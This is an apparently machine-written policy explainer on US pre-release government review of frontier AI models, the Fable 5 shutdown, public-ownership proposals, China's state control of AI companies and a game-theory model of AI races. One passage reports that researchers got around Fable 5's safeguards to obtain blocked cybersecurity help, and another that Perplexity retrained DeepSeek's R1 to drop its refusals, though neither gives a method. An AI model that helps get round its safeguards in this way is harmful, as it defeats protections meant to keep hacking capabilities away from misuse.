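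A developer that goes along with every stage could wait much longer than thirty days to release its model to the public. The thirty-day period runs only until the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order sets no limit on how long those partners have the model before the public does.

### How a model comes to be "covered"

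Under the White House order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and uses a classified set of tests to decide how advanced a model's hacking abilities must be for it to count as "covered". A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered and, if so, work with the government to choose the trusted partners.

The order left the details to a framework, which officials finished by the August 1 deadline but didn't publish. In August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited people briefed on the framework, who said it covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with limited access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to share models that were nearly ready for release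 rather than early versions.

The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. This is a big gap if the aim is to keep hacking tools away from criminals, since nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it. One argument for the exclusion is that the best open models are Chinese, so delaying American ones would give developers more reason to build on Chinese models. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that staff from Nvidia, whose chief executive advocates open models, took part in the White House meetings, though that doesn't show that Nvidia caused the exclusion.

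The security rules are sensible precautions against theft, but they don't cover what the government itself may do with a model. The NSA protects the government's secret networks and also breaks into other people's. A model that finds software flaws is useful for both jobs, and the agency could have it weeks before most defenders do. The order calls for limits on how the government uses the models it receives but leaves the details to the unpublished framework, so people who worry about surveillance can't check them.

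### What the order rules out

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The law firm WilmerHale concluded in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that the government cannot veto launches and that developers control when they release their models. A compulsory license would have needed support from a statute, and Just Security, a site on law and national security, points out that the order doesn't rely on any statute.

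The clause protects companies less than it seems to. It limits only what officials can do under that section, and another part of the order preserves every power agencies already have by law, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. The order also creates no rights anyone can enforce in court, so a company couldn't sue under it if the voluntary review became compulsory in practice. Presidents routinely put both provisions in executive orders, so they don't suggest an intent to mislead, but they mean that the promise of no licensing depends on the administration's restraint.

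The order sets no penalty for refusing to take part, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts or get early access to federal cybersecurity resources.

### What happened to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The order had its first test on June 12, ten days after Trump signed it, when the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its newest public model, Fable 5, and the restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to do cybersecurity work they should have blocked. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

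Anthropic and the government disagree about whether the order was necessary. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The company reviewed what it believed was the report behind the order and found that the technique exposed only minor flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. But according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, an anonymous White House official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". It is hard to say who was right because the government never published its evidence.

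Fable 5 came back on July 1, after 19 days. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious use, and coordinate with the government on how it releases current and future models. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organizations. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that the Commerce Department reserved the right to bring back the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic's later cooperation is poor evidence that the framework is voluntary, because the company had already promised to cooperate to get its product back.

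While Fable 5 was still off, OpenAI was preparing an open launch of GPT-5.6, which it had been showing to the government for about a month. On June 26, at the government's request, it gave the model to only about 20 companies instead. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each of them. OpenAI put it more mildly, writing that it had "shared" the companies' participation with the government. It added that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend against hackers. The administration cleared the model for a broad launch by July 8.

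OpenAI had its own reasons to comply. It described the limited preview as the surest way to a broad release within weeks, and it wanted to help shape the permanent process. But it also knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

### Reviews under the finished framework

Both cases came before the framework, so they are better evidence of how the administration behaves than of how the framework works. The best-known review since then is of OpenAI's Astra, the first model the company rated "critical" for hacking ability. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the review a "productive process". He said it was voluntary, then added, "But we of course did it."

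Most other information about the framework comes from a lawsuit. The advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on September 1, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The first records released filled 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest.

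On October 30 the government withheld another 30 records in full, but it had to list them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list, which includes:

- the framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31;
- a draft executive order from May 24, which the government offered as its record on the legal authority for the framework;
- 28 messages to AI companies, sent between June 25 and September 17, naming the partners cleared to use a covered model before its release.

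The messages, which began five weeks before the framework was finished, suggest that the government was closely involved in choosing who got early access, and that it did so more than twice a week on average. The government explained that the names came from confidential customer lists submitted by companies. That is a fair reason to withhold the names, but it doesn't explain why the public can't see the rules for choosing them.

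The White House has also made other government reviews of AI models less visible. Officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to pause its public reports while the order took effect, according to unnamed sources cited by The Wall Street Journal and reported in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### Is it really voluntary?

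Critics on both the left and the right say the government has in effect created a licensing system for AI models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, argues that the Fable 5 order was an implicit threat to every other developer. It gives the example of an administration that secretly names the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaves out its Democratic counterpart, but it offers no evidence that this has happened. *What Should Be Done*, published in June 2026 by the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already called the order "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

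Critics who call this licensing are mostly right about the few companies at the frontier. These companies can legally refuse a review, but the government has shown that it can take a model offline within hours and keep it there for weeks. No frontier developer is known to have refused since. The word "licensing" goes too far in one respect, because companies currently face much of the burden of a license without the criteria, deadlines and right of appeal that a licensing law would have.

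It is harder to say whether the government has used this power badly. Models that can break into computer systems are a serious danger, and even Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. The Atlantic Council piece describes a practical version of this, in which the government could keep its technical tests secret but would have to publish its criteria, justify any shutdown in a written finding, and send that finding to Congress within 48 hours. The shutdown would expire after 30 days unless officials produced new evidence. Under these rules, the government could still have acted on Fable 5, but outsiders could have judged its decision.

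Semafor reports that more than two dozen groups from the left and right have asked the White House to publish the framework. Companies outside the process don't have to wait for a review, but they complain that they can't tell when their next model might need one, or whether larger rivals are getting better treatment. Nolan (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is co-sponsoring a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would put oversight under civilian leadership. Trahan argues that oversight shouldn't be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

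### Two plans for public ownership

Early access lets the government influence when a model comes out. Owning shares in an AI company could give it a say in everything the company does and some of the profits.

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders proposes a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, paid in stock. The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund that would make direct payments to Americans and later help pay for health care, education and housing. Sanders argues that the public should share in the wealth because AI companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge, mostly without permission or payment.

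Sanders also wants the government to have a say in how the companies are run. Its shares would carry votes, and it would have equal representation on each company's board so that it could "block decisions that hurt our citizens". The plan is very different from the examples he gives, which are funds that don't exist to run an industry. Norway's oil fund invests abroad and holds small stakes in thousands of companies, and Alaska's fund also spreads its investments widely. OpenAI and Anthropic have both suggested public funds with a stake in AI's growth, but the passages Sanders quotes are about sharing wealth and don't mention control.

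Trump has talked of a "partnership" in which the government might take stakes in leading AI companies. This sounds more like a negotiated deal than a tax. The only figure to emerge was 5%, from the unconfirmed report about OpenAI. No deal seems to have resulted, and Congress hasn't passed Sanders's plan, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act.

### What half the shares would let the state decide

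Suppose an AI company has 100 million shares with one vote each. To give the public half of the company, it would have to issue 100 million new shares, which would cut an investor's 10% stake to 5%. Issuing 50 million, or half the existing number, would give the public only a third. A "50 percent tax" could mean either, but Sanders's title makes clear that he wants the public to own half of the company.

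Now suppose that the company's board has ten members, five of them government directors, and decides by simple majority. The Pentagon demands that the company end its ban on using its model for mass surveillance. The five government directors vote to drop the ban and the other five vote to keep it. The vote is tied, so the motion fails and the ban stays in place.

But the government's directors can also block board decisions. If a lawsuit against the Pentagon, like Anthropic's, needed the board's approval, five votes against would stop it. The government's directors could also hold up a budget or the appointment of a new chief executive until the other directors made concessions on surveillance. Courts might expect directors with a conflict of interest to stay out of some of these votes, but a new law could change that.

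The government would be even stronger at a shareholder meeting, because some investors never vote. If the holders of 20 million private shares didn't vote, the government would cast 100 million of the 180 million votes, or 56%. It could then replace the other directors, unless the law reserved their seats. Sanders presents the rule of equal representation as a source of public power, but it might also be the private owners' best protection, because it would reserve those seats.

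Elections would decide who controlled these votes, so they might not go to the pro-worker government Sanders imagines. An administration like the one that blacklisted Anthropic could have used them to get its way without a court fight.

### Do people want control or a share of the money?

The polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults about public ownership and found 69% support, or 64% when the question named Sanders. If about half the sample saw each version, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 4.5 points, so the 5-point drop is only just large enough to suggest that naming Sanders reduces support.

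Support for Sanders's plan doesn't show whether people want the state to control AI companies. The plan combines payments to the public with voting power for the government, and someone who wants only the payments can still support it. People also seldom turn down a share of someone else's profits when a poll question doesn't mention a cost.

Other polls suggest that money is the bigger attraction. Most Americans told Pew that they doubted the government's ability to regulate AI, and few told YouGov that they trusted politicians with technology, so it would be odd if most of the same public wanted politicians' appointees on the boards of AI companies. Some people may want to take power away from the companies' leaders, whom most Americans also distrust, without necessarily wanting the government to have it.

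A better poll would randomly split its sample. Half would hear about shares that pay dividends but carry no votes, and the other half about shares with votes and board seats. If support were much lower in the second group, that would be good evidence that people want the dividends but not the control that comes with voting shares and board seats.

### Objections to public ownership

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst who favors free markets, argues that public ownership would harm competition and free speech. His argument about competition is strong, because a government that owned half of today's largest AI companies would lose money whenever a newcomer beat them, and so would have a reason to write rules that keep newcomers out. Investors might also avoid funding the next big AI company if they expected the "one-time" tax to be repeated.

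Supporters of public ownership can reply that AI is already concentrated in a few companies, and that the public gets little in return for accepting this. That is a good argument for taxing the companies more, but it doesn't show that the government should own them.

The worry about speech is even more serious, because people ask chatbots about politics. A government with half the votes in an AI company could press it to change how its model describes the president, and users would probably never find out. Billionaires can already do this with the models they own, but users who distrust one company's model can switch to a rival's. Switching would help much less if the same government owned half of each company.

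Bruce Schneier, a security expert, argues that a government that decides when a model is safe to release shouldn't also profit from releasing it, because that creates a conflict of interest. The June order shows how this could matter in practice. If the government had owned half of Anthropic at the time, shutting down Fable 5 would have reduced the value of its own shares. That might have made it more careful about the evidence, or led it to ignore a real danger.

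Owning shares in particular AI companies would give the government more reason to favor them than taxes do, because it profits from every successful company through taxes. Keeping the fund separate from the regulator would help a little, although the president could appoint the heads of both. Non-voting shares would remove much of the problem of control but leave the financial conflict of interest. A small stake like the one reported for OpenAI has the same conflict, since a company could offer shares in the hope of easier reviews.

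David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, warns about a central government AI. Neither ownership plan would directly create one, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would remain separate companies. But a common owner with half the votes in each could make them adopt the same rules, share data, or stop competing. Sacks isn't neutral, since he helped block a voluntary review that was far milder than public ownership. Still, the danger grows with the size of the stake, and at 50% it is worth taking seriously.

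### The telephone takeover of 1918

The United States has taken control of a communications industry before. In July 1918, during the First World War, Congress authorized President Woodrow Wilson to take over the country's telephone and telegraph systems. Postmaster General Albert Burleson, who had long wanted the post office to run them, took charge at the start of August. Most of the companies' managers kept their jobs, and the government compensated the owners. Burleson raised long-distance rates and began charging new customers for connection. The government handed the systems back a year later, about nine months after the fighting ended.

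The state ran the telephones without owning them, which was almost the reverse of Sanders's plan for it to own half of each company and leave managers to run them. The case shows that Congress can give the government control of a private industry within weeks when it fears a foreign enemy, and that such control can end. Customers who disliked the higher charges had little reason to want it extended, and Congress had limited it to the war, whereas shares in a permanent fund have no end date.

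The episode also supports Thierer's worry about speech. While Burleson ran the telephones, he also used wartime laws to keep antiwar newspapers out of the mail. Another official with both powers might not do the same.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

People who expect AI to be as dangerous as nuclear weapons often look to the Atomic Energy Act, which President Harry Truman signed on August 1, 1946. The act transferred the wartime bomb program from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. It made the government the owner of all material that could fuel a bomb and of nearly all the plants that produced it. It also made information about atomic weapons secret by default, even if a private scientist had discovered it.

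The atomic industry is a weak precedent for public ownership of AI. The U.S. government built that industry itself, so it didn't have to take it from private investors, whereas private companies developed today's frontier models, which many millions of people already use. The atomic industry also depended on rare material and enormous plants, which are easier to guard than a computer file. AI's closest equivalent is the supply of advanced chips. Congress later loosened even the nuclear monopoly, allowing private companies to own reactors under license in 1954 and nuclear fuel in 1964.

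The act is a better guide to how a government should take such powers. Congress debated an earlier bill that would have given the military a larger role, rejected it after scientists protested, and chose a civilian commission. It also set up a joint committee of both chambers to oversee the commission. Although the technology was among the most secret in the world, the law governing it was public. The June order, by contrast, has an intelligence agency decide which models count, under a framework the public can't read.

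Trahan's argument for a civilian agency is close to the one that won in 1946, when Congress put atomic energy under the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Civilian control made it clearer who had to answer to Congress, but it didn't make the government more restrained, and the commission built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons over the next two decades.

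## How China's government controls its AI companies

American politicians who warn about losing the AI race nearly always mean losing it to China. Part of that fear is about how China's government treats its own companies and citizens, and that treatment is documented. The government decides which chatbots can launch, what they can say about politics, and who can buy the companies that make them. But it leaves most frontier model development to private firms that compete hard with each other.

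### Approval before launch

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice the filing works as a license, because officials can hold up a launch until they are satisfied. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, describes the requirement as covering services that can sway public opinion or mobilize people, and nearly any public chatbot could do that. By the end of February 2026, 796 services had completed the process. Eleven months earlier the total was 346, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). Companies must separately file their algorithms with the regulator's national office, according to *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

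China's 2023 rules require AI output to reflect "core socialist values" and forbid content that could undermine state power or national unity. A technical standard from 2024 set out a way to test models for this. The company writes one set of questions that its model should refuse and another that it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set must include questions about China's political system and history, so a model can't pass by refusing every sensitive question.

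Other rules would probably be popular in a democracy. Since July 15, 2026, companies that offer human-like AI companions may not design them to make users emotionally dependent, and must give children and old people extra protection. The Beijing law firm Merits & Tree (2026) notes in its monthly newsletter on new rules that companies can't escape liability by blaming the machine's "autonomous behavior". Foreign firms also have to file, and Apple's and Samsung's AI services for phones were among seven that completed the process that month.

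The regulator also checks services after launch. In the first phase of a clean-up campaign that began in April 2026, it took action against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of content, according to the same newsletter. These are the regulator's own totals, and they combine unregistered apps, unlabeled AI images and weak content filters, so it is unclear how much of this broad enforcement is political.

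China still has no general AI law, though its main planning agency promised on July 31 to speed up work on one. For now, the rules come mostly from government agencies, which can change them much faster than a legislature could.

### State money, board seats and party branches

The state is also a major investor. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes how public money has reshaped the funding of Chinese startups and set off a debate about whether it leaves enough room for risk. Officials may have to answer for public money lost on a failed startup, which gives them a reason to back safe companies over inventive ones. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute reports that state-linked organizations account for nearly a quarter of registered generative AI services.

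Much of the money comes from local governments, which may want jobs and factories and care very little about which lab builds the smartest model. The city of Liuzhou invested 200 million yuan (about $28 million) in UBTECH, a robot maker, to bring its robots into the city's car industry. Wuhan has proposed helping companies pay for the AI computing they use. American Affairs describes a division of labor among central, provincial and city governments that has no American equivalent.

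A small stake can give China's government a lot of power over a company. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats. Senator Sanders, by contrast, wants half the shares of American AI companies in order to get half the board seats.

The Communist Party also has a presence inside companies. Its charter calls for a branch wherever at least three members work, and company law requires firms to accommodate it. In a private firm, the branch doesn't normally run the business, and there is little public evidence of branches deciding how a lab trains its models. But they give the Party a way to learn what is happening and make its wishes known. The Party can also turn to a 2017 law that obliges all organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work. A company that objected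 would have to argue its case in courts that answer to the Party.

### Passports and the sale of Manus

Restrictions on people may be the strongest form of control, since a lab's value depends heavily on a few researchers. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* relayed insiders' accounts that DeepSeek staff who worked on models had to hand in their passports, though it was unclear whether the company or the authorities had ordered this. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reported that by May 2026 the practice had spread to other private firms, and that people doing important AI work needed official approval to go abroad. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, points out that Beijing has long held the passports of academics and managers of state-owned companies.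 Applying this to private AI companies is new. All these accounts rest on unnamed sources, and nobody seems to have published a rule stating whom the restrictions cover.

The clearest public case of state control is Manus, which makes an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports. Its parent company had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it laid off staff in China and moved to Singapore, and in December Meta bought it for about $2 billion. Chinese officials opened a security review the next month. In March they called the two founders to Beijing for meetings and then barred them from leaving the country, according to Reuters (cited in Quartz, 2026). Meta insisted the deal was legal.

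On April 27 the planning agency prohibited Meta's investment in Manus and told both sides to withdraw from it. The decision was one line long and gave no reason beyond "laws and regulations", according to Crellin's *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (2026). Meta complied. In August Manus told some users that it would delete data they had created since the purchase, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). By September the founders were running Manus as an independent company again. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) described its ownership as unresolved and reported talk that the Chinese company Tencent might become the largest shareholder.

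Governments often block foreign takeovers. The United States made a Chinese company sell the dating app Grindr in 2020. But Manus was legally a Singapore company and Meta is American, so an order from Beijing might have had little force by itself. Holding the founders probably gave the order much of its force, although Meta also had reason to avoid a fight because it earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers. Anthropic, by contrast, could challenge the Pentagon's blacklisting in court, and its executives remained free to travel and to criticize the government during the case.

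The case also affected other companies. The planning agency announced in April that it would scrutinize foreign investment in Chinese AI much more closely, especially from the United States, and *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* describes a chilling effect on founders. Moving to Singapore had seemed like a way to get American money and customers. Founders who want those now have a reason to leave China before they build anything the government would want to keep there.

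### What the state can make DeepSeek do

These powers extend even to DeepSeek, China's best-known lab, which started without state money. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it from his hedge fund until 2026. DeepSeek still had to file its chatbot with regulators, as every public AI service in China must. The chatbot refuses questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. During the 2026 clean-up, DeepSeek added software to detect anomalies in its training data. Officials in its home province have screened investors before letting them meet its managers.

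The government does not necessarily own much of the companies it controls. When DeepSeek first raised outside money, in June 2026, Liang put in about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan himself, according to Jiang (2026) in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. Many people had expected the state's main chip fund to lead the round. The deal valued the company at about 400 billion yuan, so the new money bought around 12.5% of it, with at most 7.5% going to investors other than Liang. Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, names Tencent and the battery maker CATL as the largest outside backers.

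DeepSeek raised about $15 billion more in October, according to *China’s AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B* (Gonzalez, 2026). The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that powerful state-backed institutions joined this later round. They may want influence over DeepSeek, or just a share of a very valuable company.

Officials have found it harder to direct DeepSeek's technical work. The Financial Times reported that in 2025 they encouraged the company to train its next model on chips from Huawei, a Chinese technology company. The training runs kept failing, and DeepSeek went back to training on Nvidia chips. The company also doesn't seem to have taken its goals from the state, which mostly wants AI in factories and public services. Liang told investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek was interested only in what would make its models more intelligent.

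The government also can't control DeepSeek's open models once people abroad have downloaded them. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained a copy of R1 to answer questions that the original avoided. Most users won't retrain the models, though. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models. The center belongs to a rival government, but anyone can run a similar test on the same models.

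The Chinese state can make DeepSeek censor its chatbot, and it can probably keep the company's researchers in the country. It could very likely take over the company if it chose to. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, will keep his independence only as long as officials think he is more useful to them in charge.

### Surveillance and censorship

China's best-documented surveillance system predates chatbots. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that police used in Xinjiang, the western region where most Uyghurs live. The app connected to a database that combined personal records with data from checkpoints and other sources, and flagged people for police to investigate. Reasons could include using an unusual amount of electricity or avoiding the front door. This evidence is strong because it comes from the app's own code.

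There is also evidence that such systems work as political control. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that the places that bought more had less unrest later. The companies that won the contracts then developed more new software, including for commercial customers. Surveillance contracts may therefore be one way the state has sped up its AI companies, at least in facial recognition.

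There is less evidence that the government uses newer language models for surveillance and censorship. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to work on a tool for monitoring social media posts about protests in the West. The users described it as a service for Chinese security agencies, but OpenAI couldn't confirm this. A month later TechCrunch reported on 133,000 leaked examples for training a language model to flag posts on sensitive subjects, from corruption to Taiwan. Nobody established who had compiled them. Both cases fit what the government already does with simpler software. A language model should be much better than a list of banned words at catching sarcasm and hints.

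None of this supports Vice President Vance's warning that Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. There is strong evidence that China's government uses AI to control people in its own territory. It is reasonable to infer that officials would use it on people abroad if they could, and the tool OpenAI found may be an early example. But dominating a foreign population would require power over other countries, which a good surveillance system at home doesn't provide.

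### China's case for human control

China's leaders present themselves as the cautious side in AI. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang said that however the technology develops, "it should be under human control" (Pandaily, *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*). The government published a thirteen-point plan for global AI governance at the same event. A year later, President Xi Jinping gave the opening speech and called for a "symphony of global cooperation" (Ng and Chan, 2026, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*).

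The main result so far is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia (Caixin Global, 2026). The United States isn't a member. The organization is outside the United Nations, although the UN's secretary-general attended the signing.

Defenders of China's new AI governance body see it as a way to give poorer countries a voice. Tsinghua CISS (2026), a Chinese university center, highlights the offer of 5,000 training places for people from developing countries. Outside China, a 2025 *Nature* editorial, *China is leading the world on AI governance*, urged governments to take part, arguing that a body to coordinate AI regulation was in every country's interest. According to Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained*, critics worry that Beijing's model would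 increase state influence over technology. China also gains if countries that join buy Chinese AI and adopt Chinese standards.

Both readings can be true, since a country can sincerely want international rules and also want to write them. A better test is whether China accepts limits on its own most advanced models. A new organization whose members mostly want access to AI is unlikely to ask for such limits.

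The phrase "human control" also doesn't specify which humans. China's leaders want AI that obeys people because a system that ignored its operators would threaten the Party as much as anyone. This makes their concern about losing control of AI more believable. But a promise of human control offers little comfort to someone who fears a government's use of AI, since the system in Xinjiang was under human control.

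### Is there one state project to build superhuman AI?

Some of the case for an American crash program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and then something beyond it, rests on the idea that China already has such a program. AGI means AI that matches human abilities across the board. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the story of a two-way race to AGI misleading, because China's strategy puts long-term development first. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *China is running multiple AI races* summarizes an argument by Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution that Chinese firms are competing mainly on efficiency, adoption and robotics.

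By contrast, the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that Beijing can pursue AGI while spreading AI through the economy. It describes a national system in which the state builds computing centers, pays for research and sets standards, while firms such as Alibaba turn breakthroughs into products. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI a certainty and superhuman AI the ultimate goal.

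Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". It reports that the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 directs the country to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence" and treats this as separate from ordinary large models. A scientist who works toward AGI also briefed the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, in April 2025. But the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI, and the government's AI agenda for 2026 puts concrete uses first.

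Chinese labs also disagree about how to reach human-level AI. Many of their scientists think it will have to learn by acting in the physical world through robots, while American labs are betting more on AI that writes code and speeds up its own development. Qian suspects that scarce chips have made the robotics approach more attractive in China, because it draws on the country's strength in manufacturing. Some Chinese labs are still working on self-improving AI without calling it that. A state-backed institute in Shanghai reported a system that found over 100 new neural network designs in two days, and described the work in the government's preferred language of practical adoption.

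This record suggests that China has no single state project to build AGI. Several state-backed institutes are pursuing it by different routes, alongside private companies that compete for the same researchers, chips and customers. That doesn't mean China isn't trying. A dozen well-funded efforts could get there as fast as one big one, and policy documents are a poor guide to what labs are doing. Jamestown and Qian disagree about how much Beijing's leaders care about AGI, but neither describes a Chinese Manhattan Project. If the Politburo decided to start one, its powers over people and companies would let it move quickly. The travel limits suggest that it already sees top researchers as a national asset.

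### Does state control slow companies down?

Some Americans argue that regulation would let China win the AI race, and others argue that China's government gives its companies an unfair advantage. Both claims have some support, because the Chinese state affects different parts of the AI business in different ways.

Filing takes time. In Beijing, which had approved 216 large models by February 2026, officials had cut the average wait to two months by giving companies individual guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). That is twice the 30 days American developers may spend in their government's voluntary review, a delay that matters when Chinese models trail American ones by only months. But the rules apply to services for the Chinese public, so a lab can keep training its next model while it waits. The growth in filings also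 suggests that companies have adapted to the process. China's experience therefore gives little support to the claim that any review before release would cripple American labs, but it doesn't prove that review is harmless, because nobody can observe how the same companies would have done without it.

The Chinese government also helps AI companies with public money and contracts, most clearly in robotics and surveillance. This support probably does less for frontier models. DeepSeek became famous without it, and the company's biggest shortage is of advanced chips. American export controls cause that shortage, and subsidies can only partly relieve it.

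The newer controls on people and takeovers may do the most damage, though the damage will take years to show. Keeping researchers' passports stops them from leaving, but it also gives younger researchers a reason to start their careers abroad. Damien Ma, who directs the think tank Carnegie China, told a Singapore newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent.

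## Game-theory models of an AI race

Many American politicians argue that the United States must speed up AI development because China will do so regardless. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is a way to check that argument. A formal model can show what someone has to believe for racing to make sense, and how a race can endanger everyone even if nobody in it is reckless by nature. Its inputs are guesses, so it can't predict the chance of an AI disaster.

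### Racing to the Precipice

Much of this work builds on a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. They imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, under these rules:

1. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
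3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first.
4. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's success. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care which team builds a safe AI, while for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster.

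Armstrong and his co-authors then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

### A worked example

Suppose two teams have full enmity and know each other's capabilities, which are 1.0 for the leader and 0.7 for its rival. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.4, it would score 0.6. The rival could cut its safety to 0.05 and win with 0.65. That would leave a 95% chance of disaster, but with full enmity the rival gets nothing from losing, so even a 5% chance of success is better.

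The leader anticipates this, so it lowers its safety until the rival can't beat it even with no precautions. Once the rival has cut its safety to zero, both teams score 0.7 when the leader's safety is 0.3, and the slightest further cut puts the leader in front. The leader wins with a safety of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the rival's capability were only 0.2, the leader would be 0.8 ahead and could win with a safety of 0.8, and the risk would be 20%.

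These figures match the paper's formula, in which the leader's safety equals the capability gap divided by enmity (*e*), up to a maximum of 1. The formula follows from the rival's incentives. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the rival must cut its own safety below *s* minus the gap, so it can expect at most that much from winning. If it loses, it expects (1 − *e*) × *s*. It stops trying to win once losing is worth at least as much as winning, which happens when *s* is no greater than the gap divided by *e*.

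Armstrong and colleagues gave this formula only for the leader. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager later worked out, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), that the trailing side's safety is 1 − *e* times the leader's, which is zero at full enmity. Halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 would double the safety of a leader who is 0.3 ahead, from 0.3 to 0.6, and cut the risk from 70% to 40%.

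In this example, the trailing team makes the leader dangerous just by being close behind, even though it never builds the AI and so never causes the disaster itself.

### More teams, more enmity and more information

The worked example fixes the gap between the teams. Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk across all the gaps that chance could produce. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

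| What teams know about capabilities | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 2 teams, full enmity | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, full enmity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about their own | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Only their own | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

More enmity between teams never makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. The risk also depends on µ, which is how much capability counts relative to cutting corners on safety. When µ is 1 and the teams have full information, the risk of disaster at full enmity is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. When µ is close to 0, teams take no precautions.

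More teams can reduce the risk if µ is high and each team knows only its own capability. At a µ of 10 and full enmity, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. In that situation only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to win against four others.

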